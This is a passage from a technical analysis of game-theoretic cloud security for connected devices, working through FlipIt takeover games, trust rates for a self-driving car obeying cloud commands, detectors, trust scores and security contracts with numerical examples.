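This undermines the convexity step. At *p* = 0.1 the possible pairs of values form a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 4), which is a convex set. The ratio is 0.5 everywhere on that line except at (0, 0), where it is zero. The only outputs are therefore 0 and 0.5, and the vertical drop is missing from the graph. Using the pairs instead of the ratios does not help, because FlipIt's answer then jumps from 0.25 to 0 at (0, 0).

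The car example therefore has no Gestalt Nash equilibrium under A1, although its payoffs can satisfy all five assumptions:

- If *p* is below 0.1, the car obeys everything, and FlipIt gives 0.25.
- If *p* is above 0.1, the car refuses everything, and FlipIt gives 0.
- If *p* is exactly 0.1, FlipIt gives 0.25 for any positive trust rate and 0 for a trust rate of zero.

Letting the car sometimes obey high-risk commands would not help, because those commands are worth more to the attacker and less to the defender, which raises *p*.

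The cap of 0.1 on *p* in equilibrium then holds only because there are no equilibria, and *p* still rises to 0.25 in the cycle each time the cars start to obey. If the attacker's cost is high enough to keep *p* below the threshold even under full trust, there is an equilibrium and the cap holds, but strategic trust adds nothing because the cost already keeps *p* low.

### A service that is worth defending anyway

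A1 is implausible when applied to the defender. A carmaker uses its servers for maps, software updates, fault reports and customer accounts, and would want them back from an attacker even if no car took steering commands from them. Suppose holding the service is worth 1 a month to the defender when the cars ignore its commands, and obeyed commands add as much as 3 more. At full trust the total is still 4. The attacker still earns 2 at full trust and nothing when the cars ignore the commands.

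This small change repairs the proof. The values are now 2*q* and 1 + 3*q*, so with equal costs

*p* = ½ × 2*q*/(1 + 3*q*) = *q*/(1 + 3*q*)

Full trust still gives *p* = 0.25. As *q* falls, the attacker loses interest faster than the defender does, and *p* falls smoothly to zero. The ratio takes every value from 0 to 0.5, so the vertical drop is back and the curves have to cross. To find where, set *p* to 0.1:

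*q* = 0.1 + 0.3*q*, so *q* = 0.1/0.7 = 1/7

In equilibrium, the car obeys about one in seven low-risk commands, and the attacker controls the service a tenth of the time. The defender resets the service once every seven months, and the attacker takes it over once every 35 months.

The defender earns the extra 1 whichever message it sends and however the car responds, so the repair gives it no new reason to prefer one message to another in the signalling game. The repair also fits the assumptions of *Flip the Cloud*, which require only that a sender prefer an obeyed signal to an ignored one, so the payoff of an ignored signal need not be zero.

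For other numbers, let *b*_A and *b*_D be what obeyed signals are worth to the attacker and the defender at full trust, *s* what the service is worth to the defender without them, and *C* the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. If the trust threshold is below one half, the equilibrium trust rate is

*q* = 2*Cp\*s*/(*b*_A − 2*Cp\*b*_D)

If the bottom line is zero or negative, or if the result is above 1, the car should obey every low-risk command.

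In the formula, *q* is proportional to *s*, which few designers will have measured. If the service is worth 0.5 to the defender without the steering, the car should obey one command in 14. If it is worth 2, the car should obey two in seven. The trust rate falls to zero as *s* does, and at zero the equilibrium no longer exists, which is the case A1 describes.

An attacker may also have other uses for the service, such as selling customers' location data. Suppose this is worth 0.5 a month to the attacker even if no car obeys a command. If the car refuses every command, FlipIt gives *p* = ½ × 0.5/1 = 0.25. This is an equilibrium, since the car is right to refuse and the attacker still gains by staying, and *p* is two and a half times the threshold. So the cap also requires that an attacker have little to gain from a service that the device ignores. A designer can help by running the steering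 service on separate servers that store nothing worth stealing, but then the service loses some of its separate value to the defender too.

### Cheaper security raises trust before it lowers *p*

The carmaker can make takeovers more expensive, for example by patching flaws at every reset. In the repaired example, with the defender's cost fixed at 1, this has the following effects.

| Attacker's cost | *p* if the car obeyed everything | Equilibrium trust rate *q* | Equilibrium *p* | Car's average gain per command received | Defender's monthly payoff |
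|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

As long as the car obeys only some commands, *p* stays at the threshold of 0.1. Raising the attacker's cost deters attacks at first, but the car responds by obeying more often, which makes the service a more attractive target and brings *p* back to the threshold. A carmaker that doubles the attacker's cost from 1 to 2 would therefore see no drop in how often intruders take over its service. The benefit is that its cars obey half of the commands instead of a seventh.

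All of that benefit goes to the defender. Under partial trust, the car can mix obeying and refusing only because it is indifferent between them, so its average gain is zero, the same as for a car with no cloud connection. The car starts to gain only when the attacker's cost passes 2.5, because it already obeys every signal and further security now lowers *p*.

The defender doesn't always gain either. In the first row, where takeovers are cheap, it earns 0.94 a month, less than the 1 it would earn if the cars ignored the service and attackers left it alone. Offering steering commands attracts attackers, and fighting them costs more than the few commands the cars obey are worth.

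The equilibrium with partial trust is also unstable, according to Pawlick's slides, whereas the one with full trust in low-risk signals is stable. At *p* = 0.1, the car has no reason to prefer a trust rate of one in seven over any other. If the rate drifts up to one in four, *p* rises to 0.14 and the car's best response is to refuse everything, which restarts the cycle. The designer therefore has to calculate the rate and fix it in the software instead of letting each car choose its own best response.

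Errors in the estimates can then cause losses. If the attacker's value for obeyed commands is 3 instead of 2, a trust rate of one in seven gives *p* = 0.15, and the car loses 0.07 per command received.

These results make partial trust a poor goal for a designer. If full obedience would give a *p* above the threshold, it makes more sense to change the conditions. In the example, it would be enough to multiply the cost of a takeover by 2.5 or divide the cost of a reset by 2.5. Raising the trust threshold above 0.25 would also work, and a designer can do this by limiting the harm from a false low-risk command to less than three times the gain from an honest one.

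### Announcing a trust rate in advance

The car does slightly better if it can commit itself publicly to a rate below the equilibrium one. The attacker and the defender then choose their frequencies in response to that rate, which gives *p* = *q*/(1 + 3*q*). Each command the car obeys is worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p* on average, so its gain per command received is

*q*(1 − 10*q*/(1 + 3*q*)) = *q*(1 − 7*q*)/(1 + 3*q*)

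The gain is zero at *q* = 0, where the car never obeys, and at *q* = 1/7, where *p* reaches the threshold. It is positive in between and highest where 1 − 14*q* − 21*q*² = 0, at *q* ≈ 0.065. The car then obeys about one command in 15, *p* is about 0.054, and the gain is about 0.03 per command. An honest service that the car always obeyed would be worth 1, so commitment recovers about 3% of the benefit.

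Commitment helps more when security is nearly good enough. At an attacker's cost of 2.5, the car could announce that it will obey a third of the commands and gain 0.11 on average, compared with zero under full trust. At a cost of 5, the best rate to announce is full trust.

The lower rate also gives some protection against bad estimates. At one command in 15, the car still gains unless the attacker values obeyed commands at more than about 3.7 a month, nearly twice the assumed figure.

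The carmaker's promise to stick to the trust rate is hard to keep. With *p* at 0.054, the car gains 0.46 on average from each command it obeys, so it would do better to obey them all. If attackers expect the carmaker to let it do so, they will attack as though it already had. The rate needs to be hard to change, and above all the cloud service must not be able to change it. If the same service delivers the car's software updates, an attacker who takes over the service can set the rate to 1.

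Committing to a fixed reset rate helps the defender far more than committing to a fixed trust rate. In FlipIt, the defender resets less often when attackers lose interest, which is why they come back. If the carmaker instead commits to 1.1 resets a month, for instance in its contract with a safety regulator, the attacker no longer gains from takeovers, as the FlipIt analysis showed. The car can then obey every low-risk command and gain 1 on each, and the defender's payoff is 2.9 a month, compared with 1.14 in the equilibrium with partial trust. The commitment still depends on secret reset dates and a sound estimate of the attacker's value. The car's designer should ask for a fixed reset rate before deciding how much to trust.

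### Whether attackers know the trust rate

A lower trust rate reduces *p* only if attackers expect it. If they assume that cars obey every command, *p* stays at 0.25. A car that obeys one command in seven then loses 0.21 per command received, so it would do better to refuse them all.

The assumption that attackers know the rate is reasonable for a mass-produced car, because anyone who buys one can read its software. An owner can also estimate the rate without breaking into anything, by counting how often the car follows commands from the honest service. The assumption is much weaker for a control system that only one factory uses, or for an insulin pump whose maker doesn't publish how the pump handles remote doses. In those cases, publishing the rule is part of the defence, even though the usual instinct is to keep security settings secret.

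An attacker who knows the trust rate may still not respond to it as the model requires. Some attackers prepare for years, and a change in the cars' software will not make them abandon a takeover. Others gain from having access they may use later, so the present trust rate matters little to them.

The model also assumes that the attacker's gain is proportional to *q*, but whether this holds depends on how the car makes its random choice. If it makes a new choice for every command, an attacker can keep sending commands until the car obeys one. At a trust rate of one in seven, the chance that the car obeys at least one command out of ten is 79%. If a single obeyed command is enough for the attacker to get the full value of 2, the service is worth about 1.57 a month to the attacker and 1.43 to the defender, and FlipIt gives a *p* of about 0.55 instead of 0.1.

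It is safer to draw once for a longer period, such as a month, so that one car in seven obeys the cloud throughout and the other six steer themselves. An attacker who wants to harm as many cars as possible then gains in proportion to the number that obey, as the model assumes. This also avoids frequent switching between the two controllers, which can make a car unstable. The honest service's benefit still grows in proportion to *q*, but the same few cars receive it for a whole month and carry all of the risk. Before using such a scheme, a carmaker would have to explain to the owners of those cars why they were chosen.

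## Choosing among several cloud services and paying for their security

A car may get its position from one cloud service, road conditions from another and steering commands from a third. Each service has its own probability of being compromised. The car combines their signals into one estimate of its position, so the value of each service depends on which others the car uses.

### The price of rejecting a service

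Suppose snow covers the lane markings and the car estimates its position from its wheel sensors alone. The estimate's *variance*, the average of its squared error, is 1 square metre. Two cloud services also report the car's position, each with a variance of 0.25. A Kalman filter weights each source by one divided by its variance, so the wheel sensors get a weight of 1 and each service a weight of 4. The variance of the combined estimate is one divided by the sum of the weights:

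- with neither service, 1/1 = 1
- with one service, 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20
- with both services, 1/(1 + 4 + 4) = 0.11

The car loses 0.09 by rejecting one service if it already uses the other, and 0.80, about nine times as much, if it has already rejected the other.

When the car rejects a report, Pawlick and colleagues set that report's innovation to zero but leave the filter's gains for the other reports unchanged. In the example, the remaining service then keeps a gain of 4/9 when it should have 4/5, and the variance is 0.36 instead of 0.20. A designer should recalculate the gains for the services the car accepts.

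In this example, an attacker who controls a service shifts its reports by 2 m, and two attackers would push in the same direction. If the car uses one service, a false report moves the estimate by 4/5 of 2 m and adds 2.56 to the squared error. If it uses both services and one report is false, the estimate moves by 4/9 of 2 m, which adds 0.79. If both reports are false, they add 3.16. The table gives the expected squared error. In the last column, both services run on the same servers, so an attacker who takes over one also controls the other.

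| Probability of compromise of each service | Use neither | Use one | Use both, separate takeovers | Use both, one shared takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.53 |

At 0.35, using both services is better than using neither, because a correct signal partly offsets a false one. A car that evaluated each service separately would reject both, since either one alone makes the estimate worse. Using both is better only if the services are taken over independently. If they share servers, the car should use one service at 0.20 and neither at 0.35.

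Rejecting one service also changes attackers' incentives to target the others. When the car drops one service, the damage from a false report by the other rises from 0.79 to 2.56, so the remaining service becomes a better target. Pawlick and colleagues leave out this effect for simplicity by letting each sender's payoff depend only on its own message and on whether the device trusts it.

### How quickly the choices multiply

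With *N* services, the device could trust any of 2^*N* sets of services, which means 16 sets for four services and about a thousand for ten. Pawlick and colleagues therefore model each service with its own FlipIt game but use a single signalling game for all of them, in which the device decides which services to trust all at once.

The device's payoff depends on who controls each service, whether each message is low-risk or high-risk, and whether the device trusts it. That makes 8^*N* cases for *N* services, or 4,096 for four. Many of these are equivalent, because the sender and risk label of a rejected message don't affect the payoff. Each service then has only five distinct cases, which leaves 625 to simulate for four services but almost ten million for ten.

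A designer with many services needs a shortcut, but the obvious one, adding a service whenever it helps, can fail. The car in the table would start with no services at 0.35 and never add any, because neither helps on its own. For this car, starting with both and dropping one whenever that helped would give the right answer.

### Whether an attacker needs one service or all of them

*FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues) extends FlipIt to several resources and compares an attacker who must control all of them with an attacker who needs just one. The device's rule for using signals from its services can determine which of these attackers it faces. If a car averages the signals, an attacker can shift the estimate by taking over one service, but if the car acts on a command only when two services agree, the attacker has to take over both.

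In the running example *p* is 0.25, too high for the car to obey a single service. If the car uses two services and takeovers are independent, an attacker controls both with probability 0.0625 and neither with probability 0.5625. When an attacker controls only one service, the other does not send the same false command, so the car's belief that a command sent by both is false is at most 0.0625/0.625 = 0.10. This equals the trust threshold, so at *p* = 0.25 the car would break even between obeying and ignoring the command. At *p* = 0.20 the belief would be 0.06, and the car should obey.

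An attacker who takes over both services at once can undo much of this. Suppose this happens once every two months. If the defender resets both services on the same day each month, the attacker holds both for a quarter of the time on average, and the second service adds no protection. If the defender resets them half a month apart, the attacker holds both for only an eighth of the time, but holds at least one for three eighths of the time instead of a quarter. Staggered resets are therefore better for a car that acts only when the services agree, and simultaneous resets are better for a car that one bad service can mislead. Laszka and colleagues likewise find that an attacker who needs every service and an attacker who needs only one can lead to opposite conclusions.

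The services may also share one security budget. *Stackelberg-Game-Based Defense Analysis against Advanced Persistent Threats on Cloud Control System* models a single defender who divides limited resources among cloud units that serve different machines. The attacker, whose resources are also limited, sees the division and then picks its targets. (In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds.) The separate FlipIt games in *iSTRICT* share no budget, so better protection for one service never weakens another.

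### The adaptive algorithm

Pawlick and colleagues search for an equilibrium across all the services with a procedure of ten steps:

1. Set the cost of a takeover and of a reset for each service, and guess the starting probabilities of compromise and everyone's starting strategies.
2. Find the best kind of message for each attacker and each defender, given how the device responds.
3. Update the device's beliefs about each service with Bayes' rule.
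4. Find the device's best set of services to trust for each pattern of low-risk and high-risk messages.
5. If any strategy has changed, return to step 2. Otherwise, go on.
6. Calculate what each service is now worth to its attacker and its defender.
7. Solve the FlipIt game for each service with those values.
8. Turn the takeover and reset rates into new probabilities of compromise.
9. If these have changed, return to step 2.
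10. Report the result.

Steps 2 to 5 solve the signalling game, and steps 6 to 8 solve the contest for each service. If step 9 finds no change, the result is a Gestalt Nash equilibrium.

In the example, four services sent measurements to a pair of vehicles. Services 1 and 2 reported positions, and services 3 and 4 reported compass readings, which are much harder to attack. The initial guesses for the probability that each service was compromised were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.15. The attackers began by sending mostly high-risk messages and the defenders mostly low-risk ones. Nothing changed after the fourth round. By then the attackers had switched to low-risk messages to imitate the defenders, and the vehicles still rejected some of those messages. Attackers could compromise services 1 and 2, while services 3 and 4 were fully secure.

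The FlipIt cost-ratio formula, *p* = ½ (*c*_D/*c*_A)(*v*_A/*v*_D), gives nearly the same answer without iteration. Under the assumptions of the existence proof, a low-risk signal that the device obeys is worth less to the attacker than to the defender, so *p* is at most half the cost ratio *c*_D/*c*_A.

| Service | Cost of a takeover (thousand dollars) | Cost of a reset (thousand dollars) | Cost ratio | Upper limit on *p* |
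|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |

The formula also makes services 3 and 4 by far the safest, but not fully secure. Whenever a service is worth something to the attacker, *p* in FlipIt is above zero, and Pawlick and colleagues state that a fully secure service cannot be part of an equilibrium. Rounding may explain the discrepancy. The numerical solution may also be the cause, because an attacker who only breaks even does equally well by never attacking, and a solver can return either answer. The difference hardly matters to the vehicles, but the result does not prove that the compasses are beyond attack.

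### What nobody has proved about convergence

Even when its five assumptions hold, the proof in *iSTRICT* that an equilibrium exists does not show that the algorithm finds it. Pawlick and colleagues recommend the algorithm for cases where those assumptions fail, but in those cases the proof does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The evidence that the algorithm converges is one example with one set of starting values. In the car example, where takeovers and resets cost the same, step 9 never ends the search.

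Steps 2 to 5 can also repeat forever. Suppose *p* is 0.02, which is low enough for the car to obey high-risk commands. The attacker switches to them while the defender keeps sending low-risk ones, so the car comes to treat high-risk commands as the attacker's and refuses them. The attacker then goes back to low-risk commands. Nobody now sends high-risk ones, so Bayes' rule no longer gives a belief about them. If the program goes back to 0.02, the car obeys them again and the loop restarts. If the program keeps the last belief instead, the loop ends.

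Searching in small steps works for the car example once the service has some separate value to the defender. The program lowers the trust rate by 0.01 whenever *p* is above the threshold of 0.1 and raises it by 0.01 whenever *p* is below, rather than jumping to the best response. Starting from full trust, the rate falls until it alternates between 0.14 and 0.15, on either side of the equilibrium rate of 1/7. With several services, a designer should also start the search from different guesses, since there may be more than one equilibrium.

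### Paying an outside provider for security

If the carmaker buys the cloud service from another company rather than running it, that *provider* becomes the defender, and the carmaker no longer knows what a reset costs or how carefully the provider works. *Security as a Service for Cloud-Enabled Internet of Controlled Things* (Chen and Zhu, 2017) applies contract theory, the part of economics that studies how to pay someone who knows more than the buyer. The buyer cannot see the quality of the provider's security, so it offers a menu of contracts, written so that each type of provider picks the one meant for it. The contract then affects how hard the provider works to keep control of the service in a FlipIt game.

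In a simple version for the car, a contract sets a number of resets a month, *f*, and a monthly fee, *w*. An efficient provider (E) pays *k*_E for each reset and a costly one (C) pays *k*_C, which is higher. The menu has to meet two pairs of conditions. The *participation constraints* ensure that neither type loses money on its own contract:

*w*_E − *k*_E*f*_E ≥ 0 and *w*_C − *k*_C*f*_C ≥ 0

The *incentive constraints* ensure that neither type earns more from the other's contract:

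*w*_E − *k*_E*f*_E ≥ *w*_C − *k*_E*f*_C and *w*_C − *k*_C*f*_C ≥ *w*_E − *k*_C*f*_E

Suppose a reset costs the efficient provider 0.5 and the costly one 1, and the carmaker wants two resets a month from the first and one from the second. The costly provider needs a fee of 1 to break even. The efficient provider could take that contract and earn 0.5, so the carmaker has to offer it at least 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 for two resets. The costly provider would lose 0.5 by accepting 1.5 for two resets, so it doesn't choose that contract. If the carmaker could see which type it faced, it would pay the efficient provider only 1. The extra 0.5 is called an *information rent*.

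In the two-type version of the model, the buyer asks both types for the best quality, each type's profit is constant, and the buyer offers no contract if the resulting service could not keep the machine stable. Whether the carmaker should do the same depends on how much harm a compromised service does. Suppose attackers take over the service once every two years whatever the provider does, so that *p* is 1/48 with one reset a month and 1/96 with two. Suppose also that a provider can manage at most two resets a month and that the types are equally common.

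| Menu | Fee, costly provider | Fee, efficient provider | Average monthly cost if a compromised month does 100 of harm | Average monthly cost if it does 200 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reset from the costly provider, two from the efficient one | 1 | 1.5 | 2.81 | 4.38 |
| Two resets from both | 2 | 2 | 3.04 | 4.08 |

Asking both types of provider for the best security is cheaper for the carmaker when a compromised month does more than 144 of harm. Below that, the carmaker saves money by accepting less security from the costly provider, partly because a less demanding basic contract reduces the efficient provider's rent.

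### Contracts when nobody sees the break-in

The menu sorts providers by their costs but does not ensure that they do the work. A provider could accept 1.5 for two resets a month, do only one and keep the money it saves. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. *Dynamic Contract Design for Systemic Cyber Risk Management of Interdependent Enterprise Networks* (Chen, Zhu and Başar, 2019) studies a network owner who hires a security manager and cannot see the manager's effort. The owner sees only how risky the network is over time, which also depends on chance, and bases the manager's pay on that risk. When the risk evolves linearly and the costs are quadratic, the owner does as well as if the effort were visible.

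That result depends on the owner being able to observe the risk. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring a computer's risk under persistent attack by the fraction of time the attacker controls it in the game FlipIt. The owner cannot observe that fraction, so it would have to base its payments on an estimate.

A contract could instead penalise the provider for each discovered break-in. Suppose the carmaker has a 10% chance of discovering a takeover in each month that it lasts. Cutting the resets from two to one saves the provider 0.5 a month and raises *p* by 1/96, so the expected number of discoveries rises by only 1/960 a month. To deter this, the penalty must be at least 480, almost 27 years of fees, which few providers could pay. Even an honest provider would expect to lose 0.5 a month to penalties and would want a higher fee to cover it. The penalty would also give providers a reason not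 to look for intruders, or not to report the ones they found.

*Applying agency theory in a complicated context* (2026) distinguishes outcome-based cloud contracts, which centre on results such as uptime, from behaviour-based ones. Uptime suits an outcome-based contract because the customer notices an outage within minutes. For hidden takeovers, it is more practical to pay for behaviour that an auditor can check. *Auditing a Cloud Provider's Compliance with Data Backup Requirements* (Ismail, Kiennert and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar problem as a game in which a customer needs to verify that the provider keeps the backups it promised. If the carmaker inspected one randomly chosen month in twelve and could always tell whether that month's resets had taken place, a penalty of 6, or four months' fees, would be enough.

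The inspection is hard to make reliable because an intruder who controls the servers can edit their logs. The cars themselves can count how often the service changes its signing key, and an intruder cannot fake that count by editing the logs. However, a new key does not show that the provider also rebuilt the software behind it.

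## Using detectors and checks on the cloud's computation

An audit can show, months later, whether a provider did its work, but the car has to decide about a command within a fraction of a second. In that time, a detector may raise an alarm, or the car can test whether the service calculated its answer correctly.

### How an alarm changes the decision

In the running example, an attacker controls the service a quarter of the time, and the car should refuse low-risk commands because *p* is above the trust threshold of 0.1. Suppose the carmaker adds a detector that raises an alarm on 80% of the attacker's commands and 5% of the honest ones (invented numbers). Out of 400 commands, 100 come from the attacker and 300 from the honest service.

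| | From the attacker | From the honest service | Chance that the attacker sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 15 | 0.84 |
| No alarm | 20 | 285 | 0.066 |

The car should now refuse the 95 commands that trigger an alarm and obey the other 305. It gains 1 on each of the 285 honest commands and loses 9 on each of the 20 false ones. The net gain is 105, or about 0.26 for each of the 400 commands received. Without the detector, the car can do no better than zero.

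A detector's true-positive rate, *β* (not the *β* of the utility formula), is the share of the attacker's commands that trigger an alarm. Its false-positive rate, *α*, is the share of honest commands that do. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to the odds of compromise, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are 1 to 3 here. An alarm multiplies the odds by *β*/*α* = 16, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*) = 0.21.

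Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the belief after an alarm to 0.96 but would barely change the belief after silence. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% would lower the belief after silence to 0.017. This car loses most when it obeys a false command, so it benefits more from the higher detection rate.

The detector replaces the single threshold of 0.1 with two. The car should obey a command that triggers no alarm as long as

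*p* ≤ (1 − *α*)*G*/((1 − *α*)*G* + (1 − *β*)*L*) = 0.95/(0.95 + 1.8) ≈ 0.35

It should obey a command even after an alarm if

*p* ≤ *αG*/(*αG* + *βL*) = 0.05/(0.05 + 7.2) ≈ 0.007

Above 0.35 the car refuses everything and below 0.007 it obeys everything, so the detector affects its decisions only between those values.

### How attackers respond to a detector

Those figures assume that attackers keep trying as often as before. With the detector, the car obeys only 20% of an attacker's commands, so a month in control is worth 0.4 to the attacker instead of 2. The car still obeys 95% of honest commands, so the service is worth 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85 a month to the defender, including the 1 that it is worth without steering. With equal costs, FlipIt gives

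*p* = ½ × 0.4/3.85 ≈ 0.052

At this lower *p*, an alarm raises the car's belief to 0.47 and silence lowers it to 0.011, so the car should still refuse after an alarm and obey otherwise. The two games are consistent with each other, which makes this a Gestalt Nash equilibrium. It is more robust than the equilibrium with partial trust because the car is no longer indifferent, so a small error in *p* does not change its decision. The car gains 0.81 per command received, about three times as much as when *p* stayed at 0.25, so most of the detector's benefit comes from deterring attacks.

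Attackers can also learn to avoid the detector. In this equilibrium, the defender resets the service only once every five months. Takeovers happen about once every four years and last two and a half months on average, long enough for an intruder to find out which commands set off an alarm. Suppose an attacker finds commands that do as much harm as before but trigger the alarm only 20% of the time. Control is then worth 1.6 a month to the attacker, *p* rises to 0.21, and a car that still obeys when there is no alarm loses 0.74 per command.

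The car breaks even if the detector catches about 41% of the commands from attackers who are trying to evade it. A high detection rate on old intrusions is weak evidence that the detector will reach this figure, because those intruders did not know about it. An attacker who cannot take over the service may also trigger false alarms, so that the cars ignore the service even though it has not been compromised.

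### Signalling games with evidence

*Flip the Cloud* and *iSTRICT* contain no detector of this kind, but a related model does. *Deception by Design* (2015) added evidence of deception to a signalling game, and *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* works out the equilibria in detail. The sender has type 0 or 1 and sends a message of 0 or 1, which is honest if it matches the type. The detector raises an alarm with probability *β* if the message is a lie and *α* if it is honest. The receiver tries to guess the type, and both types of sender want the guess to be wrong.

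In this application, a network's defender sets up *honeypots*, decoy computers that no legitimate user touches. The defender is the sender, and the intruder is the receiver, who wants to attack real machines and leave honeypots alone. Real machines normally look active and honeypots inactive, but the defender can fake either appearance, and the intruder may notice the fake. If the intruder's detector catches 90% of fakes and raises false alarms 30% of the time, the result depends on the share of honeypots. The boundaries in the table follow from formulas in Pawlick's slides.

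| Share of honeypots | What the defender does | What the intruder does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Makes all machines look active, or all inactive | Attacks, whatever the evidence |
| 0.09 to 0.19 | Makes all machines look active | Attacks, whatever the evidence |
| 0.19 to 0.67 | Fakes the appearance of some machines of each type | Believes the appearance after silence, and usually disbelieves it after an alarm |
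| 0.67 to 0.83 | Makes all machines look inactive | Withdraws, whatever the evidence |
| Above 0.83 | Makes all machines look active, or all inactive | Withdraws, whatever the evidence |

In the middle range, the senders cannot all send the same message in equilibrium. The receiver believes messages that trigger no alarm and disbelieves those that do. A lie therefore misleads the receiver if the detector misses it, with probability 1 − *β*, and a true message does so if it triggers a false alarm, with probability *α*. Both types of sender want to mislead, so they compare these two probabilities.

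With the 90%/30% detector, a lie works 10% of the time and the truth 30% of the time, so telling the truth is the better way to deceive. The paper calls such a detector *aggressive*, meaning that *β* is greater than 1 − *α*. With the 80%/5% detector from the car example, a lie works 20% of the time and the truth only 5%, so senders prefer to lie. That detector is *conservative*. If the receiver's two kinds of mistake cost the same, the share of true messages in the middle range is

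*β*/(*α* + *β*) for an aggressive detector

(1 − *β*)/((1 − *α*) + (1 − *β*)) for a conservative one

These give 75% for the 90%/30% detector and 17% for the 80%/5% detector.

The same updating applies to the car. With the car's gain and loss in place of the receiver's stakes, the honeypot formulas give the two thresholds, 0.007 and 0.35. The result about honesty does not apply, because an honest cloud service wants the car to judge it correctly and so has no reason to lie, while an attacker gains nothing by admitting what it is. The service and the attacker both keep sending low-risk commands, and an aggressive detector lowers the attacker's payoff without making it more truthful.

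In the paper's numerical experiments, among detectors with the same *β* − *α*, the receiver does best with one whose two error rates are equal. For the car, the best choice depends on whether attackers have adjusted. The detectors below all have *β* − *α* = 0.75.

| Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Car's gain per command if *p* stays at 0.25 | *p* after attackers adjust | Car's gain per command after they adjust |
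|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 5% | 0.26 | 0.052 | 0.81 |
| 87.5% and 12.5% | 0.38 | 0.034 | 0.81 |
| 95% and 20% | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.78 |

While *p* is high, the aggressive detector in the last row is clearly best, because a missed attack causes nine times as much loss as a false alarm. Once attackers have adjusted, attacks are so rare that false alarms cause most of the remaining loss, and the aggressive detector loses its advantage.

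The last row also requires the carmaker to commit to the rule by building it into the software, as it would a trust rate. At *p* = 0.015, an alarm from that detector raises the car's belief to only 0.07, so a car free to choose would obey even after an alarm, and attackers would return.

### Trust scores and the patient attacker

A car that receives commands for years can update its belief again and again. Ge and Zhu do this with their trust score, the probability that the sender is honest, and they count side evidence such as alarms as well as the sender's behaviour. With *s* for the score, and *d*(*m*) and *a*(*m*) for how often the defender and the attacker send message *m*, the new score after a message and a silent detector is

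*s d*(*m*)(1 − *α*) / (*s d*(*m*)(1 − *α*) + (1 − *s*) *a*(*m*)(1 − *β*))

After an alarm, *α* and *β* replace 1 − *α* and 1 − *β*. The car starts with a score of 1 − *p* = 0.75. If both senders use a command equally often, the score becomes 0.93 when the detector stays silent and 0.16 when it raises an alarm. Ge and Zhu report that, in a simulated attack on a chemical plant, repeated updating corrected a defender's mistaken first impression of a user.

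The formula assumes that the same party controls the sender throughout, but control of a cloud service can change. Suppose the car updates its score once a day and the detector raises no alarms for 30 days. The calculated odds of compromise fall to about 1 in 10²¹. If an attacker then takes over, it would take alarms on 17 consecutive days to bring the calculated probability of compromise back above 0.1. The score is by then so high that the car ignores the alarms that should warn it of the takeover.

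Ge and Zhu advise excluding old records for this reason. A more exact remedy is to add to the belief, before each update, the chance that a takeover has happened since the previous update. If a takeover happens every two months, that chance is 1/60 a day. The belief before each day's check then never falls below about 0.02, and a single alarm raises it from that level to 0.26, so the car stops acting on the cloud's signals at once. If the alarm was false, one day without an alarm brings the belief back to 0.07.

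This still gives too much weight to repeated silence, because it treats each day's result as independent evidence. A detector that misses an attacker's method today will also miss it tomorrow. If the detector never catches one kind of intruder, who accounts for a fifth of the attacker's time in control, and always catches the rest, the first silent day lowers the belief that the attacker is in control from 0.25 to about 0.06, and later silent days do not lower it further.

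Good behaviour is even weaker evidence. An attacker can copy the honest service, and good behaviour should then leave the score unchanged. Many trust systems for connected devices nevertheless raise the score after each good interaction, which lets an attacker build up trust and then exploit it. Researchers call alternating between good and bad behaviour an *on-off attack*.

*A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) compares two common ways to average past behaviour when an attacker alternates between good and bad behaviour. A cumulative average falls too late, because the good record outweighs the recent harm. An average that gives more weight to recent behaviour falls quickly but also recovers quickly once the attacker behaves well again. In *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), an attacker earns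 a score of 0.8165 with five good tasks, attacks, and is back at 0.8045 after four more good tasks. With a forgetting factor and a circuit-breaker that trips at the sixth task, the score recovers much more slowly. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) instead uses a penalty that grows with each bad transaction.

Such remedies suit a marketplace, where the same participant makes many small transactions, better than a steering service, where one bad command may cause a crash before the service's score falls. A lasting penalty would also punish an honest defender who regains control of the service. The car should restore its trust when it has proof of a complete reset, not after a run of good commands, which an attacker could also send.

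### Checking the cloud's calculations

If the service is supposed to calculate a command from the car's own measurements, the car can check the calculation without having to recognise an attack. Research on such checks mostly concerns *encrypted control*, in which the device encrypts its measurements and the cloud calculates with them without decrypting them. *Homomorphic encryption*, the technique that makes this possible, hides the data but does not stop the cloud from returning a wrong result. With many such schemes, anyone can encrypt a number of their choice, so an attacker can substitute a false command.

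The device could ask several clouds and take the majority answer, but that multiplies the computing and fails if one attacker controls most of them. In *A Verifiable Computing Scheme for Encrypted Control Systems*, Stabile, Lucia and colleagues (2024) proposed that the device instead send its real measurement along with decoys, which are invented measurements for which it already knows the correct answers, all encrypted and in random order. An attacker who wants to change only the real answer has to guess which one it is, and with one decoy each guess has a one-in-two chance of being right.

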